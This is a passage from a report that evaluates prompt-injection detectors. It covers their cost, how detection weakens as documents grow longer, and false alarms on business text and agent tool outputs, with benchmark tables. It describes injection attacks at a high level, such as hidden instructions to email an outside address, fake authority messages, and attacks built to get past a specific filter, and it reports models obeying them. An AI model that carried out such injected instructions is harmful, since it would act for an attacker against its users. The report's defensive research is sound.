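The larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes 92.4 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to Meta. The smaller one takes 19.3 milliseconds. Scanning one segment after another gives these totals:

| Document | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, 16 segments | 1.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens, 196 segments | 18 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

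Scanning the segments in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The smaller model takes nearly 80% less time, but in Meta's English test it caught 88.7% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, nine percentage points less than the larger one. Stopping at the first flagged segment saves very little computation, since nearly all documents are clean and need a full scan.

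With a cloud service, each piece also needs a network call, which may fail. If one call in 1,000 fails, a document that needs 40 calls will have at least one failure 3.9% of the time, by the same formula as for false alarms. The gateway in *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* blocks the request by default when a check fails, but its operator can choose to let it through, leaving part of the document unchecked. The gateway's time limit applies to each call, so with the three-second limit in the documentation's example, 40 consecutive calls could take two minutes. Sending all the calls at once can make some of them fail. AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 calls a minute for one checking interface and warns that a sudden burst may fail even when overall traffic is below the limit.

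Cloud services generally charge by the amount of text. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* bills by the record, which holds up to 1,000 characters, and Turbo360's guide to Azure costs lists a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records. The supplier's document takes up 32 records and costs 1.2 cents to scan. A firm whose agents read a million such documents a month would pay about $12,000, or $36,000 if the software scanned each document in all three rounds of a task.

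Repeated scanning is often the easiest overhead to avoid. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a coding assistant that resends its system prompt and the whole conversation at every turn, although only about 200 characters may be new. The post also describes a team of 15 developers whose guardrail scanned the output every 50 characters. A 5,000-character function needed 100 checks, and the team reached its quota within minutes. Scanning every 1,000 characters would have reduced the number of checks per function to five.

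AWS suggests scanning frequently retrieved documents once and storing the result. The stored result needs to expire when the text, the detector, its threshold or its length limit changes. Otherwise, a document that an older version truncated would remain marked as clean. Sample code in the coding guide scans only what the user has just typed. In the buyer's case, the filter would read the fifteen-word request but not the supplier's document. For an agent, the new text at each turn also includes every file and tool output that has arrived since the last scan.

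## How detection changes as the input grows

Some detectors can read the supplier's 8,000-token document in one pass, which avoids the problems of cutting it up. But the 40-token instruction then makes up only 0.5% of what the detector reads, whereas it would make up 10% of a 400-token email. The harmless text around the instruction weakens its signal, an effect researchers call dilution. How much dilution hurts detection depends on how a detector combines evidence from different parts of a document.

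### Averages and maximums

Suppose that a detector gives every stretch of 40 tokens a suspicion score. The scores of harmless stretches are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the injected stretch scores 3 points above the harmless average. The detector can either average all the scores or take the highest one:

| Document length in tokens | Stretches | Shift in the average, in standard deviations of that average | Typical highest score in a harmless document | Chance that the injection has the highest score |
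|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 0.21 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 3% |

In the email, the injection moves the average by almost a full standard deviation, but in the supplier's document the shift is about a fifth of one, too little to stand out from ordinary variation. Real documents also differ in subject and style, so their averages vary more than in this model, and a detector that relies on the average would do worse than in the table.

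The maximum degrades less as the input grows, because harmless text can't lower the injection's score. But a longer document contains more harmless stretches, so the highest score among them tends to be higher. An operator who uses the maximum has to raise the threshold for long documents or accept more false alarms, just as with the segment formula. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) found in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* that their detector needs a threshold that depends on length, because longer harmless emails triggered more false alarms.

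Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, has the weakness of an average. A program calculates the surprise of each token, takes the mean over the whole text and raises the constant e to that power. If the supplier's harmless text has a mean surprise of 3 and the instruction has a mean of 5, the figures are:

400-token email: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, a perplexity of 24.5

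8,000-token document: 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 5 = 3.01, a perplexity of 20.3

Without the instruction, the perplexity would be 20.1 in both cases. The instruction raises it by 22% in the email but by only 1% in the document, and an extra page of part numbers could also raise the document's perplexity by 1%. A fluent English sentence may even have lower perplexity than a price table, so the injection could lower the document's perplexity.

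Similar arithmetic applies to detectors that classify a whole document by its embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and many embedding models calculate it by averaging the vectors of all the tokens. Suppose the instruction's vector is at a right angle to the vector for the rest of the document, so the two have nothing in common. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way. It would be 0.994 between the clean email and the email with the injection, and 0.99999 between the two versions of the supplier's document, so a classifier would have to distinguish nearly identical vectors.

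*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with long prompts that engineers at Google DeepMind met when building probes for Gemini. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and these were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not prompt injections. Probes that averaged over all tokens lost the signal when the harmful part of a long prompt was small, and probes that weighted tokens by attention raised too many false alarms on long prompts. The team had trained its probes on short prompts because training on long ones took more than ten times the resources. One solution was to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average. Another was to average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and use the highest result, which reduces the effect of a single odd word without averaging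 in distant text.

### How attention spreads out

Language models and many detectors use attention to decide how much each token contributes to a result. The model gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If 40 injected tokens each score Δ higher than the harmless ones in a text of n tokens, their combined share is:

40 × e^Δ ÷ (40 × e^Δ + n − 40)

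If each injected token gets 20 times as much weight as a harmless one, the instruction receives 69% of the attention in the email, 9% in the supplier's document and 0.8% in a text of 100,000 tokens. Its share falls because the longer inputs contain more harmless tokens, even though each injected token still gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, combine this effect with the rising maximum. They derive that to stay accurate, a model needs the important passage to outscore the others by a margin that grows at least as fast as the square root of log N, where N is the number of passages the model could confuse with the important one. N need not grow in proportion to the document's length. In their experiments, when input length was fixed, distractors in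 the same format as the target harmed performance most. An injection may therefore be harder to detect in a contract full of clauses telling the buyer what to do than in a longer document without any other instructions.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution in 15 guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. They placed a harmful sample inside neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The average share of harmful samples that the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. To test the effect of length without dilution, they also filled inputs of the same lengths with copies of the harmful sample. The share then fell only from 85% to 68%, so dilution seems to cause most of the loss.

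The attention measurements fit this explanation. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the harmful sample's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five as the input grew, but it didn't fall when copies of the sample filled the input. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful sample from the models, the models caught 70% of the harmful samples in long inputs, up from 48%.

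In inputs of about 16,000 words, the guardrails also caught harmful prompts at the beginning or end 31 percentage points more often than those in between. When the harmful part made up less than 0.5% of a prompt, the models caught it 32% of the time, compared with 74% when it made up at least half. The instruction in the supplier's document is harder to catch on both counts, because it is short and in the middle.

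But the size of the drop varied widely between models. WildGuard's catch rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while the rate for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the largest model tested, fell from 84% to 69%. Cutting inputs into chunks recovered much of the lost detection in six guardrails but raised their false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a similar decline for LLaMA-3 when the number of harmful sentences stayed the same and the number of harmless ones grew. Both studies concern harmful content, which is often recognisable from its vocabulary. An injected request to search a mailbox uses the same words as ordinary office text, so the decline may be larger or smaller for prompt injection.

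### What LongPIBench tested

*LongPIBench*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests prompt injection itself in documents that people commonly give to AI systems. It has four tasks, each with 100 synthetic cases and a set of real documents:

| Task | Real documents | The attack succeeds if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Rejected submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference | Rates the paper 8 or 9 out of 9 |
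| Résumé screening | Résumés from a job site | Calls the candidate qualified |
| Code review | Code changes from GitHub | Approves the change |
| Email summary | Emails from the energy company Enron | Includes the attacker's link in the summary |

The researchers' main attack impersonates someone in authority, such as the conference chair or a hiring manager. It relies more on persuasion than on the familiar wording that phrase searches are designed to find. The target in all the defence tests was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

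The table gives each detector's range over the four synthetic tasks.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 100% | 0% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| DeBERTa | 0% | 100% |
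| Embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% |

Four of the nine detectors gave the same answer for every document, so they provided no information. The embedding-based detector never flagged anything, as expected from averaging, but a badly placed threshold would produce the same result.

Attention Tracker, by contrast, missed few injections but flagged up to 43% of harmless documents. It measures how much attention a model pays to its original instruction and treats a drop as a sign that another instruction has taken over. A long harmless document may also draw attention away from the instruction, which could explain the false alarms. Dilution can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses, depending on which signal a detector uses.

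Liu and colleagues' conclusion that no detector achieved a good balance is a little too harsh in PIShield's case. PIShield raised no false alarms in any task, on synthetic or real documents, and caught 87% of the injections in synthetic code reviews and 66% of those in synthetic papers. Many companies would install such a filter alongside other protections. But it caught only 15% of the injections in synthetic emails. Even with no false alarms among 400 harmless synthetic documents, its true FPR could be as high as 0.7%, which matters if attacks are rare.

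These error rates alone don't show that length caused the errors, because they include no results for shorter versions of the same documents. A further test provides better evidence. Liu and colleagues cut the documents into segments of different sizes and flagged a document if any segment was suspicious. For most detectors, misses rose and false alarms fell as the segments grew, as dilution and the segment formula predict. They found no segment size at which any detector kept both kinds of error low. They report this comparison as curves, without the underlying values.

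#### The same paper with more text around the attack

Another experiment measures the effect of length on whether the attack succeeds. The researchers kept the paper, the attack and the model fixed and supplied only the abstract, the abstract with two other sections, or the full paper. They also changed the task slightly, to ask for a judgement based only on the sections supplied. The attack success rates were:

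| Text supplied | No defence | Warning in the prompt | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 90% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 98% | 45% | 78% |

PromptLocate tries to find the injected passage and remove it before the model reads the document. MetaSecAlign 8B is a Llama model further trained to ignore instructions in outside content. Both defenses worked well on an abstract and much less well on a full paper. The unprotected model followed the injected instruction at every length, so burying it in a longer document did not make the model less likely to obey it.

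The bottom row may contain an error, because every value in it equals the average over all four tasks in the study's main comparison of defences. For paper review alone, that comparison gives 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. If the researchers entered the four-task averages by mistake, the real increase is even steeper, and the reported last step includes tasks unrelated to the abstracts. The step from the abstract to three sections doesn't have this problem, but the changes for both defences at that step are within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that length weakens these defences, but the sizes of the increases are less certain.

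PromptLocate's failures also show that detecting an injection is not enough to remove it. In this test, PromptLocate ran after DataSentinel, which flagged every paper, both injected and harmless. The attacks that got through must therefore have survived because PromptLocate didn't find or fully remove the injected passage. With real papers, 87% of attacks succeeded.

A comparison with older benchmarks is weaker evidence. PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign 8B let through 1% of attacks or fewer on three benchmarks with short inputs, but 45% and 78%, respectively, on *LongPIBench*. However, the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, and the study reports PromptLocate's *LongPIBench* result as 45% in its table but 74% in its discussion.

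Six of the eight models in the main attack tests were open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried the attack on newer models, including GPT-5.6, but did not test the defences on them. They warn that their results for MetaSecAlign 8B may not apply to its 70-billion-parameter version. With 100 cases per task, a result can be off by up to about 10 percentage points. The tests don't include agents that call tools. Liu and colleagues name dilution and position as plausible causes but did not test which one was responsible.

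### The same questions at two lengths

In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a benchmark that varies the length of each case but keeps the question and answer the same. They started with questions about short encyclopedia passages into which other researchers had inserted instructions. For each case, they kept the sentence containing the answer and had a language model write 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic to place on each side of it, without revealing the answer. Of the 900 original cases, 694 passed their checks. The long versions average 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens, while earlier tests of this kind typically used 100 to 300 words.

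The researchers ran five types of attack on three open models. An attack succeeded if the model's output carried out the injected instruction. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, first for the short cases and then for the long ones:

| Defence | How it works | Llama-3.2, 3B | Llama-3.1, 70B | Qwen3, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.2 → 87.4 | 70.5 → 75.5 | 76.5 → 73.5 |
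| Reminder | Tells the model before the text to ignore instructions in it | 89.8 → 85.5 | 43.1 → 81.4 | 70.5 → 71.4 |
| Instructional | Warns the model about malicious content | 85.9 → 87.5 | 51.1 → 80.4 | 64.7 → 59.2 |
| Spotlight | Marks the outside text with delimiters | 74.4 → 61.8 | 56.6 → 58.0 | 61.2 → 52.2 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after the text | 61.6 → 52.2 | 29.4 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 27.7 |
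| RAGDefender | Compares passages and removes suspicious groups | 83.1 → 87.0 | 52.3 → 81.0 | 68.7 → 66.1 |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's task and compares the results | 45.7 → 21.1 | 14.2 → 11.5 | 15.7 → 12.1 |
| INDIRECT-PIA | Uses a trained detector to find and remove instructions | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| MINE | Keeps the passages most relevant to the question | 0.5 → 1.6 | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 |

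Phan and colleagues write that existing defences lose accuracy or security as the text grows, and that warnings in the prompt become diluted. Their results support this for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, on which the attack success rates for Reminder, Instructional and RAGDefender rose by 29 to 38 percentage points. No defence's rate rose much on either of the other two models. Excluding INDIRECT-PIA, whose rate was always zero, the rate fell in 12 of the table's 21 comparisons of a defence at two lengths.

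One reason may be that Reminder's rate on the smallest model was already nearly 90%, which left little room for it to rise. That can't explain why Instructional became more effective on Qwen3, where the rate in the short cases had plenty of room to rise. This study found that warnings were diluted in only one model, so it would be wrong to expect the same increase elsewhere.

Sandwich improved on all three models. It places the user's request after the outside text, so the request stays next to the point where the model begins its answer, however long the text becomes. A warning placed before the text ends up thousands of words away from that point. This difference could explain the results for the large Llama model, although Phan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

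The attack success rate can fall while the model also becomes less useful to the user. With MELON on the smallest model, the attack success rate fell from 46% to 21%, but the share of questions answered correctly also fell, from 13% to 6%. In most of the long cases, the model neither followed the attacker nor answered the user correctly.

#### The researchers' own method

MINE selects which parts of a text to keep, without trying to recognise attacks. It divides the text into passages of one or more sentences, calculates an embedding for each, and looks for a set of passages that are close to the user's question and to one another. It gives the model only those passages, 5 from a short text or 40 from a long one. MINE would normally leave out an advertisement injected into an article about architecture. Because it embeds each passage separately rather than the whole document at once, adding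 text elsewhere doesn't change the injection's embedding.

With Phan and colleagues' method, the attack success rate changed by at most 1.1 percentage points between short and long inputs, and the share of correct answers fell by 2.7 to 4.2 points. But they designed both the method and the long benchmark, and they chose one of the method's settings using the same short cases they later reported results on.

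The results were different for an attack designed specifically against MINE and tested on the large Llama model. This attacker knows how the filter works and hides the instruction in two passages on the document's own topic, one near each end. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of the short cases and 23.2% of the long ones, and the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 65%. One possible reason is that a filter with room for 40 passages is more likely to let one of the attacker's through than a filter with room for 5.

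MINE also depends on a specific question. If the buyer asks when the supplier will deliver, the filter can look for sentences about delivery. But almost every passage is relevant to a request for a summary of the whole document, and an instruction phrased as a note about quotations might count as relevant too. The filter also relies on well-formed sentences, as the researchers acknowledge, so it may work less well on a supplier's tables of prices and specifications.

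### Where length mattered and where it didn't

In both studies, most attacks succeeded at every length when there was no defence, so models can still follow an instruction placed in a long document. Some defences in each study looked strong, or at least useful, on short inputs but failed on long ones. A vendor's test on short prompts is therefore weak evidence of how its product would treat the supplier's document.

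Two experiments give different results on how generally defences weaken as the input grows. In Liu and colleagues' length experiment, both defences that worked on an abstract became much weaker on a full paper. In Phan and colleagues' paired test, many defences did as well or better on long text. The papers in *LongPIBench* can exceed 10,000 tokens, about twice the length of Phan and colleagues' extended passages, and its main attack is more persuasive than most of theirs. A request for a rating may also be easier to manipulate than a question with one correct answer. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

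INDIRECT-PIA is the clearest example of a detector whose protection didn't weaken with length. It stopped every attack in the paired test at both lengths, including the one designed against MINE. The researchers who built it also created the short cases, so the attacks may resemble its training data. The detector also removed too much. When the injection was written as a natural change of topic in a conversation, the models answered only 4% to 18% of the short questions correctly and 20% to 26% of the long ones. A user would often have received no useful answer at either length.

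Neither study measures how an injection detector's true-positive rate, at a fixed false-positive rate, differs between a short and a long document containing the same injection. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they tested harmful content rather than injections and did not fix the false-positive rate. A vendor could run the missing test by inserting the same instructions into harmless customer documents of 500, 8,000 and 100,000 tokens and setting a separate threshold for each length to keep the false-positive rate the same.

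## False alarms on ordinary business content

The result of a vendor's false-alarm test depends on which harmless documents the vendor chooses, because some kinds of harmless text trigger detectors far more often than others. For example, a supplier's covering letter might say, "This quotation replaces our earlier offer. Please disregard all previous prices." The second sentence closely resembles a classic injection, but it is only meant to keep the buyer from using an old price list.

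Business text is full of sentences that look like prompt injections. Company policies list what staff must and must never do. A support ticket may include a request to run a command or delete a folder, and a code comment may say to ignore a warning. Security training material quotes real attacks. Whether a sentence is an injection depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and whether the user wants it carried out. A detector that receives only the text has to infer this from wording and layout.

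### Trigger words

Over-defence is the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words that are common in attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure it. They compared word frequencies in collections of attacks and harmless prompts and kept the words that were much more typical of attacks. A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three of these words, and people checked them. The four open detectors tested on this set each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. One detector flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in their code, and its attention was almost entirely on the word "ignore".

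Newer filters do better on these sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety filters on NotInject. The false-positive rate of the worst one, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. But a filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested a version of Qwen3Guard on 13 safety and security datasets and found that it missed an average of 46% of the inputs it should have flagged.

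*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that none of its classifiers with at least 4 billion parameters raised a false alarm on 125 harmless prompts. Only 50 of these prompts contained security keywords, so the actual false alarm rate on prompts with such keywords could be as high as 7%.

### Legal text, code and web pages

False alarm rates also vary with a text's subject and format. Shire and Kim tested a simple detector based on word frequencies on harmless texts from four professional fields. It flagged none of the medical texts and 1% of the financial ones, but 25% of the legal ones, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. They also changed the form of harmless security-related prompts, for example by wrapping them in JSON, a data format. Their best detector flagged 38% of the full set of such prompts in their original form and 81%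 of the altered versions. Unit 42 compared the filters on several AI platforms and found that they often flagged harmless code-review requests as threats.

Large models also raise false alarms. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. *BrowseSafe++* tested whether leading models could detect injections, using pages that contained them and copies of the same pages without them. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless copies. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its scores imply that it missed about a fifth of the injections. The harmless copies come from pages that had attracted an attacker, so these rates may not apply to ordinary browsing.

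### Replaying an agent's work

Most of these tests use prompts or pages, but an agent's detector mainly reads tool outputs, such as search results, database records and confirmations. Liu tested fifteen detectors and two language models acting as judges on this kind of text. The main difficulty was obtaining outputs that were certainly harmless, so Liu used two benchmarks that supply the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. AgentDojo simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct calls in an environment without any attack, and without a language model that could introduce mistakes. This produced 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

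To obtain injected outputs, Liu placed attack text wherever an outsider could write in the AgentDojo environment, such as in a calendar entry, and repeated the calls from the clean run. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean output of the same call. Liu had first searched for the attack text itself, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search missed every output with one type of attack. τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu added them to product names, which a marketplace seller might control.

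Liu reports each detector's false-positive rate at its default threshold to show what a company would get by installing the detector unchanged. To compare detection, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, then measured the share of injected outputs it caught. Otherwise, a detector could look better just because its default threshold is lower. The false-positive limit has to be low because attacks are rare in real use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise warns that a detector with acceptable overall scores may block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

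### How often detectors flag harmless tool outputs

The table gives Liu's results, as percentages, for eight of the detectors at their default thresholds. General text consists of software documentation, business emails and web pages. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs.

| Detector | General text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
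|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 80.3 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Sheltron | 12.0 | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Prismor | 57.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 67.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

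False-positive rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark, AgentDojo, generally also did so on the other, τ-bench. The rank correlation between the two was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Prismor was an exception, with a rate seven times as high on τ-bench as on AgentDojo.

ProtectAI v2 raised far more false alarms on tool outputs than on ordinary prose. It flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. A company that tested it only on staff emails would not find out how often it flags harmless tool outputs.

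PIGuard's results are surprising because its training was designed to reduce over-defence. Li and Liu's detector, InjecGuard, gives the same scores as PIGuard on every input Liu tried. To find words that their model wrongly treated as suspicious, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. They then added 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens to the training data. This teaches a detector that "ignore" can be harmless, but it does little to stop PIGuard from flagging the message "Password updated.", which contains no instruction.

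Layout seems to cause many of these errors. AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML, which puts a label before each value. Removing the labels from a subset of the outputs lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 20% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about the same share of injections at its default threshold. Sheltron lets users specify where a text came from. Marking outputs as tool results instead of "other" lowered its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. A company can make such changes without retraining or replacing the detector.

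### From a flagged output to a stopped task

An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, so its false alarms accumulate as they do over the segments of a long document. AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. If ProtectAI v2's errors were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm would be:

1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 ≈ 71%

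The measured share was 69.1%. The same calculation also gives about 71% for PIGuard, but its measured share was 59.8%, which suggests that more of its false alarms fell in the same tasks.

Longer tasks need much lower false-positive rates. Suppose the buyer asks an agent to go through 50 emails from suppliers. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the filter would stop 39% of such tasks. To stop only 1% of these tasks, it could wrongly flag no more than about one email in 5,000.

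A flagged output doesn't always cause a task to fail. The software may drop the output and let the agent continue, or ask a person to approve it. The agent might also have failed without the filter. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent completed when there was no attack. Adding Prompt Guard 2 left the completion rate at 56% in banking and lowered it from 76% to 71% in messaging and from 65% to 60% in travel, a difference of about one task in each of those two areas. These losses may be small partly because the filter rarely intervenes, as it also gave little protection in two of the three areas. With the filter, the success rate of the standard attacks stayed at 64% in banking, rose from 71% to 77% in messaging, and fell from 44% to 27% in travel.

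### A different winner on each benchmark

The next table shows the percentage of injections caught when the threshold allowed a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark. BIPIA is an older benchmark, with injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
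| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| Sheltron | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between those two benchmarks was 0.01, so a detector's rank on one did not predict its rank on the other. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with fifteen detectors.

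Liu attributes this to the kind of text that surrounded the attacks in the training inputs. PIGuard's public training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of them contains the attack strings used in the main test, but the training and test attacks come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables.

In τ-bench, training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was unlike the training data. Liu took the instructions hidden in the product names from InjecAgent, a collection of 62 attacks. PIGuard's training data included 53 of them, but only as short prompts. In tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of the cases with a new one.

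Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks. Its training data includes attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched the relevant public datasets and found no attack from any of the benchmarks, but the search could find only exact copies and would have missed a reworded attack.

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from these two detectors, because few others publish their training data, but other results fit it. When Shire and Kim added difficult harmless examples to their detectors' training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same style, but many remained on similar material from public collections. Prompt Guard 2 is a partial exception, because its documentation mentions no training on agents' data, yet it caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. AgentDojo's attacks often address the model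 openly, much like the direct injections that Prompt Guard 2 was trained to recognise.

The choice of harmless examples can also make a comparison misleading. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025) tested ten detectors and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. The attacks in the test were BIPIA emails and tables, but the harmless examples were ordinary prompts from a different collection. A detector could therefore do well partly by distinguishing emails and tables from prompts.

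The email and table tests used the same 11,248 harmless prompts. A calculation from the published figures shows that PIGuard flagged about 26% of them in both tests. Its precision was higher in the table test (88%, compared with 79% in the email test) because that test had twice as many attacks.

Telling a model what the user asked for helps only with some attacks. Liu gave the two judges the user's request and asked whether the tool output tried to make the assistant do something else. The judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, but no more than 15% on BIPIA. Many BIPIA attacks try to make the model do an unrelated but harmless task or change how it answers, while the judges' instructions focused on unrequested actions. Apart from PIGuard, the best approach caught 39% of the unrelated-task attacks. The instruction in the supplier's document is to email an outside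 address, which is closer to the attacks the judges caught more often.

### What a higher threshold costs

A team that can't tolerate having legitimate work blocked will raise the detection threshold and miss more injections. For ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo, lowering the false-positive rate from 20% to 1% reduced the share of injections caught from 58.6% to 0.5%. Commercial products offer the same choice through simpler settings. Google Cloud recommends Model Armor's "High" setting, which flags only near-certain violations, for services that prioritize uninterrupted use.

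Raising the threshold works best when false alarms have middling scores. In one of Shire and Kim's detectors, 32% of the harmless security-related texts scored 0.9 or more out of 1, and few scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers tried every threshold that kept the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, at 0.95 or higher on ordinary test data. Even at the best of these thresholds, their three detectors flagged an average of 23% to 28% of the security-related texts from public collections. A security team may therefore need a different detector or a separate rule for its own documents.

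Liu's detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate are probably higher than a company would get in real use. The attacks didn't adapt to the detectors, and Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless outputs that served as the test, while a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

The AgentDojo threshold also depends on only 195 distinct harmless outputs. The test counts each one three times, once for each type of attack, for a total of 585, so a 1% limit allows false alarms on only one or two distinct outputs. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate is wide, from 27% to 75%, because a few harmless outputs had high scores.

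Those 195 outputs also seem to be the easier ones. They come from tool calls whose results the attacks never changed. The test leaves out the clean versions of the other 144 outputs, in which an outsider's text can appear. Liu's totals imply that PIGuard flagged 20% of the 195 outputs and 42% of the clean versions of the other 144. A working filter has to let both kinds through, so PIGuard would need an even stricter threshold than the test used.

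Both agent benchmarks are simulations with mostly short, tidy records. Real agents also read long documents and web pages, which add the problems of truncation and segmentation. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold in a company's own system, but the warning against choosing a detector by a single benchmark score should still apply.

### Commercial products and real company text

Liu could not include commercial detectors that run as closed services. Alice, a company that sells one, compared its product with several others in 2025:

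| Product | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5.4% | 82.6% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 9.8% | 46.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| ProtectAI | 27.5% | 72.3% |

Alice ran the test and ranked first, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Some of the harmless prompts were meant to provoke false alarms, so the rates are unsuitable as estimates for office traffic.

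SecureIQLab, an independent laboratory, has started testing commercial products. It says that 8 of the 32 scenarios in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) measure false positives. Using the same scenarios for every product allows a fair comparison, but it can't show how often a filter would wrongly block a particular company's contracts and tickets. No independent test of commercial detectors on real company documents appears to be public.

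Privacy is one likely reason. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft explain that contracts and data-protection promises often forbid staff, and sometimes other models, to read customers' inputs, so the operator can see that a filter flagged something but can't check whether it was right. The researchers trained separate models on public examples to predict whether a filter's decision was correct. The best method was up to 25 percentage points more accurate than simply trusting the filter, but the gain varied greatly between datasets and was small or absent when the models received only a scrambled fingerprint of the text.

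A company can avoid part of this problem by testing the filter on its own material. The buyer's firm could replay routine purchasing tasks with files its staff have already checked, then count how many tasks the filter stops.

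## What can be done with inputs too long to filter reliably

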